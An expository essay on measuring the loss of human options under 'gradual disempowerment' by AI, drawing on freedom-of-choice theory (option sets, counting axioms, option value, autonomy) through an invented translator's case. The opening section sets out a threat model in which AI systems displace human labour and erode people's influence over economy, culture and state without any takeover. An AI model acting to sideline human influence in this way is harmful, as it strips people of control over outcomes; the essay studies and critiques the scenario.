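# Measuring the loss of human options when option sets cannot be ranked

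## Gradual disempowerment and the idea of an option set

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state little by little, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over human work and judgement, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set it out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Anyone who wants to call such a change a measurable harm has to compare what people could do before it with what they can do after it. Philosophers and economists have studied such comparisons for decades, under the heading of freedom of choice. The recurring obstacle is that a change usually removes some options and adds others, and it may then be impossible to rank the old set of options against the new one.

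### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In AI research, "alignment" usually means that an AI system does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to economies, cultures and states, which they consider more aligned the better they satisfy human wants. They think today's societies are fairly well aligned, for two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people, so a government or firm that neglects them too badly runs short of taxpayers, soldiers or workers. They consider this dependence the more important safeguard, and the easier one to overlook because nobody has seen a society run without it.

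"Gradual Disempowerment" uses the example of a cup of coffee. A customer can count on finding one because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money mainly because other people want her work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI replaces human labour, workers lose that income and, with it, their influence over what firms produce. Looms and calculators did not have this effect because each automated a narrow task and left people free to move to more complex ones, but AI may do the complex tasks as well.

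The same argument applies to the state. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which rely largely on revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. A state funded by taxes from AI companies and policed by machines would need its citizens even less. In culture, the safeguard was that beliefs and practices that ruined a community tended to die out with it. That safeguard would not apply to an ideology that AI systems could create and spread among themselves.

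Fixing a problem in one part of society can weaken people's position in another. If governments tax AI profits and pay the proceeds to people who no longer earn, they replace the lost income but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs their work. The paper describes the end point of gradual disempowerment as a humanity "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

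This argument is based on incentives, and the evidence for it is partly analogy. Rentier states show what happens when a state depends less on its citizens, but they still need human police and clerks, and history has no case in which that dependence vanished. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of several gradual scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people delegate decisions all the time and keep the power to change the goals, the rules and the delegate. On its definition, disempowerment is permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. A measure of disempowerment should therefore assess what people could still do if they wanted something different, rather than count the tasks that machines perform.

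### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero, households live well on capital income or a universal basic income, and almost all economic activity may come to serve AI operations. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

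Relative and absolute disempowerment could also occur in culture and politics. The paper compares relative disempowerment in culture to the situation of many Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and wider distribution than before while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. With relative disempowerment in politics, elections would continue and public services might improve, but voters and even politicians would have little influence over important decisions. Absolute disempowerment would mean cultural products that people can neither understand nor benefit from, and laws they cannot follow without a machine's help.

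Relative disempowerment is harder to call a loss. If a household's options are the baskets of goods it can afford, doubling its real income only adds to them. A loss appears once we also count the outcomes that people can bring about together, such as a change in what the economy produces or in who governs. The paper counts these outcomes, and it calls relative disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall below today's, because humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its choosing. A critic who thinks that only living standards matter could accept every prediction the paper makes about the economy and still deny that anyone had lost anything.

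Even absolute disempowerment mixes gains with losses. Kulveit and colleagues expect that cheap machine cognition could make some goods, such as virtual worlds full of AI characters, abundant while necessities become unaffordable. Someone who cannot pay for heating but can have any entertainment she likes has gained options as well as lost them. Most people would readily say she is worse off, but they would be judging how much warmth matters compared with entertainment, which a list of gained and lost options does not include.

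### The missing reference point

The paper puts measurement first among its four kinds of response, partly because prosperity could mask the change while it is happening. It proposes indicators ranging from labour's share of GDP to the complexity of legislation, but concedes that for many of these systems "we lack external reference points" for judging their alignment. An engineer can check a thermometer against melting ice, but we have no comparable fixed point for how well a culture serves its people. People's stated wishes may not be a reliable one because, as the paper observes, culture shapes what people want. A culture that drifted away from human interests could therefore shift those wishes in the same direction.

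Observable changes are also ambiguous on their own. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, argues that many proposed measures do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone has AI write all their code, they may have lost something important, or they may just be getting more done. The post suggests supplementing these measures with interviews of the people affected. Kulveit and colleagues also list distinguishing helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research question.

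Part of the difficulty is defining what people stand to lose. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, observe that writers who warn of losing control to AI often do not define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. They add that control is always somebody's control at some level. This matters here because a translator may control her own career while translators as a group have no say over the terms on which they work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, connects influence to choice more directly in arguing that as central systems exclude people, they have a narrower range of actions for influencing those systems. If that is right, a loss of influence is at least partly a loss of options, and options can be described in exact terms.

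### Option sets and rankings

An option is a course of action or an outcome that a person or group can choose. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2019) defines an option set as a set of feasible options of which the person must end up with exactly one, so the options exclude one another and together cover everything that could happen. For example, a person who is free to decide whether to buy insurance has the option set {buy insurance, skip insurance}. If the law requires them to buy it, the set shrinks to {buy insurance} and they have no choice. Economists also call an option set an opportunity set or a menu.

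Take an invented case. Ana is a translator. At first she can make her living by translating literature (L), translating contracts (C) or teaching (T). Then machine translation improves, and publishers and law firms stop commissioning translations from scratch. She can still teach, and she can now edit machine drafts (E) or run an AI-assisted translation agency (G). Editing machine drafts is already a familiar fate in her trade: *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators’ Roles and Identities?* describes machine translation as increasingly turning translators into "post-editors". Her option sets are

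Before: {L, C, T}

After: {T, E, G}

Each letter stands for a main occupation. If Ana could teach in the mornings and translate novels at night, that combination would be a separate option with its own letter. An option must also be feasible for Ana, so G belongs in the later set only if she has the savings and clients to start an agency.

To compare the sets we need a freedom ranking, a rule that determines whether one option set offers at least as much freedom as another. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, writes *A R B* for "*A* offers at least as much freedom as *B*". He typically requires that every set offer at least as much freedom as itself, and that if *A R B* and *B R D*, then *A R D*. He does not require the ranking to be complete, so it may leave some pairs of sets unranked.

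The most basic way to rank option sets by freedom is set inclusion. If one set contains every option in another, it offers at least as much freedom, because a person choosing from it can do everything the other set allows. Whether it offers strictly more is debatable, because the extra option might be one that nobody would ever want. If Ana had lost literary translation and gained nothing, her option set would have gone from {L, C, T} to {C, T}, and inclusion would have ranked the earlier set at least as high as the later one.

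Her actual sets overlap only in T, so neither contains the other and inclusion cannot rank them. This is usually the case. Five occupations give 31 non-empty option sets, which form 465 pairs. Inclusion ranks 180 of those pairs and leaves 285 unranked.

Two option sets are incomparable under a ranking when neither ranks above the other and they do not rank equal. The same two sets can be incomparable under one ranking and comparable under another. Ana's two sets are incomparable under set inclusion, but a rule that only counted occupations would be complete, and it would rank them equal because each contains three.

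Equality and incomparability are easy to confuse because in both cases neither option is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which uses "incommensurable" for what is here called incomparable, illustrates the difference with Joseph Raz's example of a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. But if they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. Likewise, if Ana's two option sets were equally good, a slight rise in the fees for literary translation would have made the earlier set better than the later. Someone who could not rank the sets before such a small change probably still could not rank them after it. Philosophers disagree about what explains cases like this, and some suspect vague language or ignorance.

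Treating incomparable option sets as equal leads to false conclusions. Equality is transitive, so if *A* equals *B* and *B* equals *D*, then *A* equals *D*, but incomparability is not. Under inclusion, {L, C, T} is incomparable with {T, E, G}, which is incomparable with {L, C}. An official who recorded both results as "no difference" would have to conclude that {L, C, T} and {L, C} offer the same freedom, and therefore that Ana loses no freedom when she loses the chance to teach, whatever teaching is worth to her.

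### Having fewer options and being worse off

Ana lost L and C, gained E and G, and kept T. These changes do not support the claim that she has fewer options or the separate claim that she is worse off, though people who hear about them tend to draw one of these conclusions.

Whether she has fewer options depends on how finely we divide them. The list gives her three before and three after. If contracts for banks and contracts for courts are different occupations, she had four and now has three. If a legal agency and a marketing agency are different businesses, the number rises instead. Gustafsson notices the same difficulty with insurance. A person seems to face {get insurance, skip insurance} and {buy insurance, get free insurance, skip insurance} at once.

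Whether a person is worse off depends on what the options are worth and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Ana went into the profession for the novels and finds the rest dreary. Then the change has left her worse off by her own standards, even though the number of occupations open to her is the same. If she had instead always wanted to run a business, and the new software makes one affordable, she is better off with the same list of occupations. Now suppose the agency is no longer an option, so that the later set is {T, E}, but Ana had always meant to teach and her school pays her as before. She has fewer occupations open to her, but her working life goes on as it would have otherwise. We can call her worse off only if we hold that having options is worth something even when a person does not use them.

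"Worse" could mean worse than Ana's own past or worse than the life she would have had without AI. These comparisons can give different results if publishers were going to cut their lists of translated fiction anyway. Theories of harm differ over which comparison to use.

What is true of Ana is also true of a profession or an electorate, though a group is harder to assess because its options include things no member can do alone. In each case, we need to find out whether there is any loss of options once the gains are considered, how large any loss is, and whether it harms the people who bear it.

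## Why options matter even when they are not taken

Suppose Ana, the translator, still has her original options of literature, contracts and teaching, {L, C, T}, but translates novels and doesn't want to do anything else. Then law firms switch to machine translation, contract work disappears, and her set shrinks to {L, T}. Her days don't change, and it is not obvious that she has lost anything.

Standard economic theory implies that she has not. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, explains that economists judge a budget set, meaning all the bundles of goods a shopper can afford, by the value of the one bundle she picks. If every other bundle became unavailable, they would consider her as well off as before. Sen points out that this makes sense only if options matter purely as means to what people end up with. He also separates how much freedom a person has from how important that freedom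 is for her well-being and for judging a society. Someone could therefore think that Ana's well-being is unchanged and still agree that she is less free.

People who think Ana has lost something disagree about what it is. It could be a fallback she might have needed, some of her control over her own life, or freedom itself, which some philosophers value whatever a person does with it.

### Options as insurance

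When we say that Ana would never have chosen contract work, we assume we know what she will want in future. If she might change her mind, the option has some value to her now. The economist Burton Weisbrod made this point about public services in 1964. A national park may not cover its costs from entrance fees, yet many people who have never visited would pay something to keep the possibility of going. The owner has no practical way to charge them, so may close a park that is worth keeping. Economists call the amount such people would pay "option value". Option value matters most when a closure is hard to reverse. Ana would lose little if law firms stopped hiring translators but could easily start again, and more if the training courses closed and the experienced translators retired.

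David Kreps gave the idea a mathematical form in 1979, in his work on "preference for flexibility". In his model, a person first chooses an option set, then discovers her own tastes, and only then picks an option. If we know how likely each possible future is, the value of a set *A* is

V(*A*) = Σ p(*s*) × max u(*x*, *s*)

Here p(*s*) is the probability of future *s*, and u(*x*, *s*) is the value of option *x* in that future. For each future we take the value of the best option in the set, then average over the futures.

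Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ana keeps loving novels, which makes literary translation (L) worth 10 to her, and a 10% chance that she tires of them, which makes it worth 2. Contract work (C) is worth 6 and teaching (T) is worth 5 either way. Her full set {L, C, T} is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. Without contract work it is worth 9.5, and with literary translation alone it is worth 9.2.

If Ana loses only contract work, she loses just 0.1, because teaching is nearly as good a fallback. If she loses only teaching, she loses nothing, because contract work is the better fallback. But if she loses both, she loses 0.4. Someone who assessed each loss separately, assuming the other option was still there, would get a total of 0.1 and miss most of the damage. This error is a real danger when options disappear gradually.

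Ana could also be wrong about what is best for her now. Garnett's *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* gives the example of someone who is sure that a blue car is her best means of transport. A train is better insurance against her being wrong than a red car is, because it differs more from the blue car.

Insurance explains a loss only if Ana might need the option. If contract work were worth 1 to her in every possible future, losing it would not reduce the value of her options under Kreps's formula. Anyone who thinks she would still have lost something needs a different explanation.

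### Options as part of an autonomous life

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* that options are part of what makes a life autonomous, not just a means to autonomy. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) lists his three conditions for autonomy: appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

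Raz illustrates the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food and water to keep him alive. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, adds that nobody pushed or tricked him. The man still has trivial choices, but he cannot lead his life on his own terms. Wall also imagines someone who happens to have exactly the life she would have chosen but never had an alternative. She has what she wants, but no control over whether she gets it. For Wall, autonomy depends partly on what a person could have done if she had decided differently.

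This gives Ana a reason to care about options she turns down. But for Raz, autonomy requires only an adequate range of options. After contract work disappears, Ana can still choose between translating novels and teaching. On his view, she has lost some autonomy only if that range is too small.

Raz called the question of how much control is enough "an enormously difficult problem". He suggested that people need options that let them use, throughout their lives, all the capacities humans have an innate drive to exercise. These include moving about, using the senses and the imagination, feeling affection and occupying the mind. Wall objects that an Old Order Amish community could pass this test, although he does not think it offers its members an autonomous life. He adds that the test makes too little allowance for individual differences, and that a merely adequate range can often be improved.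 If one more option would engage someone's interest, we have a reason to offer it even if that person already has enough.

Wall's most useful addition for cases like Ana's is the idea of a vital option, one that a person needs to continue the life she has chosen. His example is a man who has organised his life around family farming. If market pressure drives family farms out of business, he may no longer have an adequate range of options, however many other jobs are available. Similarly, when publishers stop hiring, a translator who has spent twenty years on novels may lose far more than a student still choosing a career, even if their option sets are identical. Wall accepts that the need for vital options conflicts with people's need for a society open to new ways of living, and that the farmer's interest in his farm may not be strong enough to oblige others to pay for it.

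Raz and Wall also disagree about morally bad options. Raz held that autonomy requires only morally acceptable options. Wall replies with the story of the painter Paul Gauguin, who in Bernard Williams's telling abandoned his family to paint in Polynesia. Wall thinks Gauguin was wrong to leave them but still had an interest in being able to go. The chapter *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* also argues that Raz went too far in denying that bad options matter. Anyone who measures autonomy has to decide whether to count bad options.

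### The value of freedom as such

If freedom has what Ian Carter calls non-specific value, Ana can lose something when an option goes, even if her remaining options are adequate and she will never need the lost one. Non-specific value is the value a freedom has simply as freedom, whatever it allows a person to do. Its specific value comes from what it allows her to do, such as practise a religion. In *A measure of freedom*, Carter (1999) argues that liberals care about both, because they want people to have a certain amount of freedom overall as well as particular liberties.

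Non-specific value can be instrumental. Money is useful to people with very different plans, and we can know this without knowing what any of them will buy. Freedom could likewise be valuable as a means to ends that we cannot name in advance. Some philosophers go further and value freedom for its own sake.

If freedom had only specific value, we could add up what each of Ana's options is worth, and saying that she had also become "less free" would add nothing. Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka concluded that talk of overall freedom is redundant in this way. Carter (2021) agrees in *Grounding Equal Freedom* that it would be redundant if we measured freedom by the value of a person's options. He concludes that we should measure how much freedom a person has without weighting options by their value, and assess that value separately. On his view, Ana has less freedom without contract work, and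 this is a loss even if other gains outweigh it.

Matthew Kramer agrees with Carter that freedom has non-specific value, but does not think we can measure freedom without judging what options are worth. He multiplies the physical extent of the actions open to a person by evaluative weights. Carter objects that this mixes the two kinds of value he had separated. Other critics define freedom as the capacity to pursue one's interests. They accept that overall freedom is worth more than the sum of particular freedoms, but think we need to know a person's interests to say how much overall freedom she has. If they are right, we cannot work out how much freedom Ana has lost without asking what contract work could have done for her.

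In *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, Pellegrino (2014) rejects non-specific value altogether, but he begins with a case that seems to support it. Rose and Vasilij are contented Communists in the 1970s. Rose lives in New York and could have chosen different politics, while Vasilij lives in Moscow and could not. Many people think Rose has the better life, although both do what they want.

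Pellegrino then describes two other lives. Ludwig is a gifted pianist whose family put him in front of a piano as a small child, and he has never been able to imagine living differently. Wolfgang has drifted freely from one failed enterprise to another and has a pointless life. Pellegrino argues that if freedom were valuable in itself, Wolfgang's life would rank above Ludwig's. It would also follow that for any set containing valuable options, some larger set of valueless options would be better, which he calls the "liberal repugnant conclusion". He proposes instead that freedom has no value of its own but increases the value of other things. On this view, Rose's politics are worth more because she could have chosen otherwise, and Wolfgang's failures are worse because he chose them freely.

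These objections are weaker against Carter than they might seem. Carter thinks that specific value matters too, so he can rank Ludwig's life above Wolfgang's because of what Ludwig achieves. The repugnant conclusion follows only if valueless options keep adding value without limit. If their total contribution levels off, one excellent option can be worth more than any number of them. And Pellegrino himself ranks a set with one valuable and one valueless option above a set with the valuable option alone. If Ana had only novels and contracts to choose from and lost the contracts, he too could say that she had lost something, because her work on the novels would be worth less without an alternative.

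### Why a measure should avoid taking sides

Ana may know which of her options are worthless to her. A government assessing millions of people's options does not, and Garnett argues that it should limit how far it relies on its own view of what is valuable. He gives five reasons:

- *Fallibility.* The state's judgements about value may be mistaken.
- *Knowledge.* Even a true judgement does not count as knowledge unless people can challenge it in practice.
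- *Progress.* Everyone can benefit from discoveries that people make by trying out different ways of living.
- *Autonomy.* Acting on one's own judgement is an essential part of a good life.
- *Reciprocity.* It is wrong to force others to comply for reasons they reasonably reject, because we do not accept such treatment ourselves.

The loss of contract work could matter to people other than Ana because of its effect on knowledge and progress. If nobody translates contracts without a machine any more, it becomes harder to tell whether machines translate them well.

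Garnett does not think these reasons always prevail. Some judgements about value are sound enough to use, and a state can reasonably give freedom of speech more weight than trivial liberties. He also denies that the number of options is all that matters. A state that allowed only heterosexual marriage but offered licences in hundreds of fonts would give couples plenty of options but almost no variety, and would do little for knowledge, progress or autonomy.

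But judging variety means deciding which differences between options matter, which depends on people's interests and values. Garnett therefore keeps a simple count of options as a partial safeguard. He would assess a person's options by their specific value, their variety and their number.

### When an extra option makes someone worse off

In "Is More Choice Better than Less?", the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that an additional option can do harm. He rejected the usual reply, set out in Pomona College's teaching notes *Dworkin on Choice*, that you can ignore an option you do not want.

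One of his cases concerns prenatal testing. Before such tests existed, parents had no say in whether their child was born with Down's syndrome. Class notes from Pomona College explain that having such a child becomes more a matter of choice once parents can test for the condition and end the pregnancy. Other people may then hold the parents responsible or put pressure on them, and the parents cannot escape this by declining the test. Similarly, once clients know that Ana could edit a machine draft, she may have to justify the time and cost of translating from scratch.

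Sometimes the harm comes from what others do with an option. A night cashier is safer if she cannot open the safe, because a robber gains nothing by threatening her. *Dworkin on choice* (Green, 2012) recounts a related argument against John Rawls's principle that each person should have the most extensive basic liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. Pointing out that people can decline to use a liberty they dislike does not defend this principle, because everyone else gets the liberty too. Someone who would never pollute can still object to a general liberty to pollute.

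There are at least two good replies to Dworkin. The first is that his cases remove an option as well as adding others. The parents' old option was to have a child without anyone having chosen the child's condition. The test replaces it with the option of having the child after declining a test or a termination. If we describe options fully enough to include these differences, the new set does not contain the old one, so inclusion no longer ranks the new set at least as high. But inclusion will then rank far fewer pairs of sets.

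Second, Carter does not need to claim that more freedom is always better overall. An option can have non-specific value and still do more harm than good. In Wall's account of autonomy, some options are harmful because they tempt people away from their own plans, and people often exercise their autonomy by making commitments, such as marriage, that limit what they can do later. He concludes that a smaller set of better options can serve a person's autonomy more than a larger one.

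### Evidence on choice overload

Deciding also takes time and effort, and choosing one thing means giving up others. According to Scientific American's *The Tyranny of Choice*, people who always look for the best option report less satisfaction with life and more depression than people who settle for one that is good enough. This is a correlation, and unhappy people may search harder.

Psychologists call it "choice overload" when having more options makes people less willing to choose or less satisfied with their choice. In the best-known experiment, published by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper in 2000, shoppers in a Californian grocery shop came across a tasting table with either 24 jams or 6. The larger display attracted more people, but only 3% of those who stopped bought any jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

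Later research did not find a general effect of this kind. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 conditions from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect of having more options was virtually zero, though results varied considerably between studies. Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 observations from 7,202 participants and found that the effect depended on how complex the options were, how difficult the task was, how uncertain people were about their preferences, and what they were trying to achieve. Once the analysis included these four factors, the overall effect of a larger assortment was statistically significant.

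The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because an average of zero can combine harm in some situations with benefits in others. They also used different evidence. Research Live's *New frontiers* reports that the 2010 analysis drew on 16 unpublished papers, whereas the experiments in the 2015 analysis all came from published articles. Journals tend to favour striking results, so the 2015 analysis may overstate the effect.

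*Let Me Think About It* (Yeganloo, Moran and Jafri, 2025) found the opposite of choice overload in experiments on charitable giving. Offering people more charities improved donations and the donors' experience. The paper concluded that donors had been suffering from too little choice.

None of this suggests that Ana is better off with two occupations to choose from than with three. Choosing an occupation affects years of someone's life, and few people can do without one, whereas a shopper choosing among two dozen jams spends a few minutes and can leave without buying any. The experiments also mostly measure purchases, satisfaction and regret. They can show that more options sometimes make choosing harder, which matters if options are valuable only for their results, but not whether a person who finds choosing unpleasant is less free.

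### What each view would have us measure

These disagreements affect what we should measure. Ana might have either of two sets of occupations to choose from. In the first, she can translate literature or teach. In the second, she can translate contracts for banks, courts or insurers.

Someone who values only the amount of freedom, and counts each occupation once, will prefer the second set because it has three options. Variety matters more when the options serve as insurance. Whatever ends the demand for bank contracts will probably end it for court and insurance contracts too, so the first set protects Ana better. Kreps's formula accounts for this, but only if we know how likely each future is and what every option would be worth to her in it.

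Wall thinks the quality of Ana's options depends on both how well they fit her own outlook and how worthwhile they really are. If Ana cares about novels above all, the first set is better by her own standards. People's impressions of how much choice they have are not a good substitute for assessing quality. The Academy of Marketing Science's *What Drives Perceived Variety*, which summarises a 2025 meta-analysis, reports that shoppers easily notice an increase from five items to ten but not from 150 to 160. If losses work the same way, someone with many options could lose several of them without noticing.

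A follower of Raz would ask whether each set reaches a threshold of adequacy. Both might, unless literary translation has become a vital option for Ana, in which case only the first does. Using a threshold means we do not need to rank every pair of sets. But it does not measure losses above the threshold, so Ana's options could shrink for years before the result changed.

Garnett combines value, variety and number rather than relying on any one of them, but this requires weights. In Ana's case, the contracts are more numerous, but novels and teaching offer more variety and she prefers them. Garnett thinks that the right weights depend on how strong the five reasons for neutrality are, and that philosophical argument could in principle settle this. Without agreed weights, we can rank two sets only when one does at least as well as the other on every dimension.

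## Measuring freedom by counting options or their variety

The simplest way to avoid arguing about weights is to count the options, giving each the same weight. By this rule, Ana's two sets of three occupations offer the same freedom. Few people accept that conclusion, but Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* that anyone who accepts three plausible principles about freedom must rank option sets by counting.

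### How three axioms lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu were interested in the value of freedom in itself, so they left out what the person prefers. They started from the basic requirements for a freedom ranking, such as transitivity, and added three axioms, which are conditions that the ranking must satisfy:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations.* All sets with only one option offer the same freedom. Ana is no freer if she can only translate novels than if she can only teach.
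- *Strict monotonicity.* Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- *Independence.* Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing a shared option from both, does not change how they rank.

Counting is the only ranking that satisfies all three. If |*A*| is the number of options in *A*, then

*A R B* if and only if |*A*| ≥ |*B*|

No single axiom requires every pair of sets to be comparable, but the axioms together do. Counting therefore ranks even the pairs that set inclusion leaves unranked.

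Foster's short proof begins by showing that sets of the same size offer the same freedom. In Ana's case, literary translation alone, {L}, offers as much freedom as editing alone, {E}, because each set has one option. Adding contract work to both keeps their freedom equal, so {L, C} offers as much freedom as {E, C}. Contract work alone also offers as much freedom as running an agency alone, so adding editing to both shows that {E, C} offers as much freedom as {E, G}. By transitivity, {L, C} offers as much freedom as {E, G}, and adding teaching to both shows that {L, C, T} offers as much freedom as {T, E, G}. Swapping one option at a time like this works for any two sets of equal size.

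When the sets differ in size, we take a part of the larger one that is the same size as the smaller one. For {L, C, T} and {E, G}, we can take {L, C}, which offers the same freedom as {E, G} because both have two options. {L, C, T} has one more option than {L, C}, so it offers more freedom than {L, C} and therefore more than {E, G}.

### Which axiom does the work

Foster weakened the axioms to find out which ones the result depends on. He started with strict monotonicity, which is questionable because the extra option might be worthless, and required only that adding a second option never reduces freedom. This allows just one new ranking, the trivial one in which all option sets offer the same freedom.

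Foster then weakened independence. Suppose running an agency (G) would offer Ana far more than either literary translation (L) or editing (E). Once she can run one, it may make no difference to her freedom which of the other two she can also do. But if {L, G} and {E, G} are equal, independence lets us remove G from both, which implies that L and E alone are equal too. He therefore kept the part about adding options and dropped the part about removing them.

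The remaining rankings all count options up to some number *k* and then stop. Foster calls this a censored count. If *k* is 1, we get the trivial ranking, and if *k* is the total number of possible options, we get ordinary counting. If *k* is 2, Ana loses no freedom when contract work disappears from {L, C, T}, but she loses some if teaching then disappears. This limit resembles Raz's idea of an adequate range, except that any *k* options are enough, however bad or similar they are.

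So even when the other two axioms are weakened to forms that few would reject, indifference between one-option sets leaves only versions of counting. Foster concludes that this indifference is the key axiom. If we drop it and keep the other two at full strength, many other rankings become possible. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice: A comparison of different rankings of opportunity sets*, gave every option a positive weight and ranked sets by their total. If literary translation has a weight of 4 and Ana's other occupations have a weight of 1, her earlier set scores 6 and her later one 3. If the agency has a weight of 5 and the rest have 1, the scores are 3 and 7. Klemisch-Ahlert also proved that all such weightings agree on how to rank two sets only when one contains the other. When neither does, the ranking that counting gives therefore depends on the decision to make the weights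 equal.

Equal weights are hard to defend when we know something about the options. Klemisch-Ahlert does not think that someone whose only option is a life with enough food and full basic liberties has the same freedom as someone whose only option is a life of starvation and severe restrictions. Foster accepts that counting may be the best we can do if we cannot tell options apart. But we usually know what people prefer, and he thinks anyone who ignores this information should explain why.

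Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, defends the axiom. Someone who can do only one thing has no choice, and in his view two people with no choice are equally unfree, whatever each has to do. This is persuasive if freedom means having a choice, but much less so if it means being able to live in a way one values. Even if Cote is right, the axiom covers only one-option sets, and comparing Ana's sets also requires independence, which is hard to defend when some options are similar.

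Pattanaik and Xu themselves pointed out a problem with independence. Suppose one person can travel only by train and another only in a blue car. If we accept that they are equally free and then offer both of them a red car, independence implies that {train, red car} and {blue car, red car} offer the same freedom. Most people would say that the train and the red car offer more. Foster's weaker version of independence doesn't help, because the example only involves adding an option. Garnett describes a more extreme case, in which one fridge contains fifty identical cans of Coke and another contains five hundred. Someone choosing a single can has ten times as many options at the second fridge but hardly any reason to prefer it.

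### What counts as one option

Counting also depends on how finely we divide the options. If we split only literary translation, into novels, poetry and plays, Ana has five options before and three after. Splitting teaching into school work, evening classes and private tutoring would leave her two sets tied, because both contain it. Set inclusion avoids this problem, because if one set contains another, it still does after we divide the options more finely, as long as we divide each option the same way wherever it appears.

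Philosophers have met the same difficulty with single actions. A driver who puts an arm out of the window may also be signalling a turn. Alvin Goldman held that these are different acts because they have different properties, so one movement could amount to indefinitely many acts. Donald Davidson held that the driver performs one act, which we can describe in several ways. Davidson's theory makes it possible to count acts, but it is not much use for counting careers, because each involves a huge number of movements.

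Cote thinks we can describe options at whatever level of detail suits our purpose. Someone studying political freedom can ask whether people can criticise their government, and need not count every sentence they might use to do it. This is sensible, but Cote acknowledges that if we describe options by the features we consider relevant, our values affect the description.

Sugden (2003), in *Opportunity as a space for individuality*, made this into an objection to measuring opportunity at all. He argues that any non-arbitrary way of dividing up the possibilities relies on assumptions about what people might normally or reasonably want to choose, so measures of opportunity are "biased against individuality and originality". For example, a list of occupations from before machine translation existed would have omitted running an AI-assisted translation agency, although someone with unusual foresight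 might already have wanted to start one.

Carter replied that Sugden had confused our reasons for choosing a measure with the measure itself, which can be neutral between different views of how to live even if we need values to explain why we chose it. Garnett doubts that this answers Sugden's objection. As he reads Sugden, the reasons for valuing individuality require a measure that is neutral in every dispute about values that anyone could have, including those nobody has thought of yet, and no measure can achieve this.

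Garnett's own answer is that we value opportunity for particular reasons, and those reasons determine what kind of opportunity we should measure. We can then argue about which measure serves them best, but we have no grounds for thinking that measurement is impossible. This seems right, but people value options for different reasons, such as insurance or as part of an autonomous life, and these may favour different measures. Garnett's answer therefore gives us a single measure only if we can agree on the reasons and how much each matters. Sugden's later *Opportunity as mutual advantage* (2010) instead proposes a way of thinking about opportunity that does not require anyone to list a person's options.

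### Measuring how different the options are

If similar options are the problem, we could say that an option adds more freedom the more it differs from what the person already has. In one natural version, if we can add either *x* or *y* to a set, we should get more freedom from whichever is further from its nearest neighbour in the set. Cote reports a proof by Martin van Hees that no transitive ranking can always follow this rule once there are four options.

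An example shows why. Four towns, numbered 1 to 4, lie an hour apart along a railway line, and different people are free to live in different sets of towns. The sets {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3} both contain towns 1 and 2, but town 4 is two hours from the nearest shared town and town 3 is only one, so {1, 2, 4} should offer more freedom. The set {1, 3, 4} shares towns 1 and 4 with {1, 2, 4}, and the remaining towns, 2 and 3, are each an hour from the nearest shared town, so these two sets offer equal freedom. By the same reasoning, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3}, which share towns 1 and 3, also offer equal freedom. But then {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 3} must offer equal freedom too, which contradicts the first comparison.

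Carter hoped that a physical measure would take care of variety. He built on a formula by Hillel Steiner, in which a person's freedom is

F / (F + U)

Here F is the number of acts that nobody prevents the person from performing, and U is the number that others do prevent. Carter follows Davidson in identifying acts with bodily movements, and he divides space and time into a grid so that the number of acts is finite. He also gives an act more weight if its foreseeable effects cover more space and time. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping and another can't, clapping adds more to the first person's freedom. When several acts would have the same effect, such as firing a gun with the left or the right hand, he counts the effect only once.

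Carter thought this explained why a choice of 21 washing powders does not offer three times as much freedom as a choice of seven. All the powders wash clothes, so what people can do with them largely overlaps. But physical overlap is a poor guide to similarity. Cote points out that meals in two pizzerias at opposite ends of a town take place in different buildings and hardly overlap. Yet he can watch a film, play chess or mark essays at the same computer, and these very different activities occupy almost the same space. Garnett adds the case of two restaurants, one with fifty varieties of wine and the other with fifty merlots. Drinking any of these wines has much the same physical effects. Garnett also reports that Carter, after criticism from Kramer, blamed his own formula for failing to treat similar options as he had intended.

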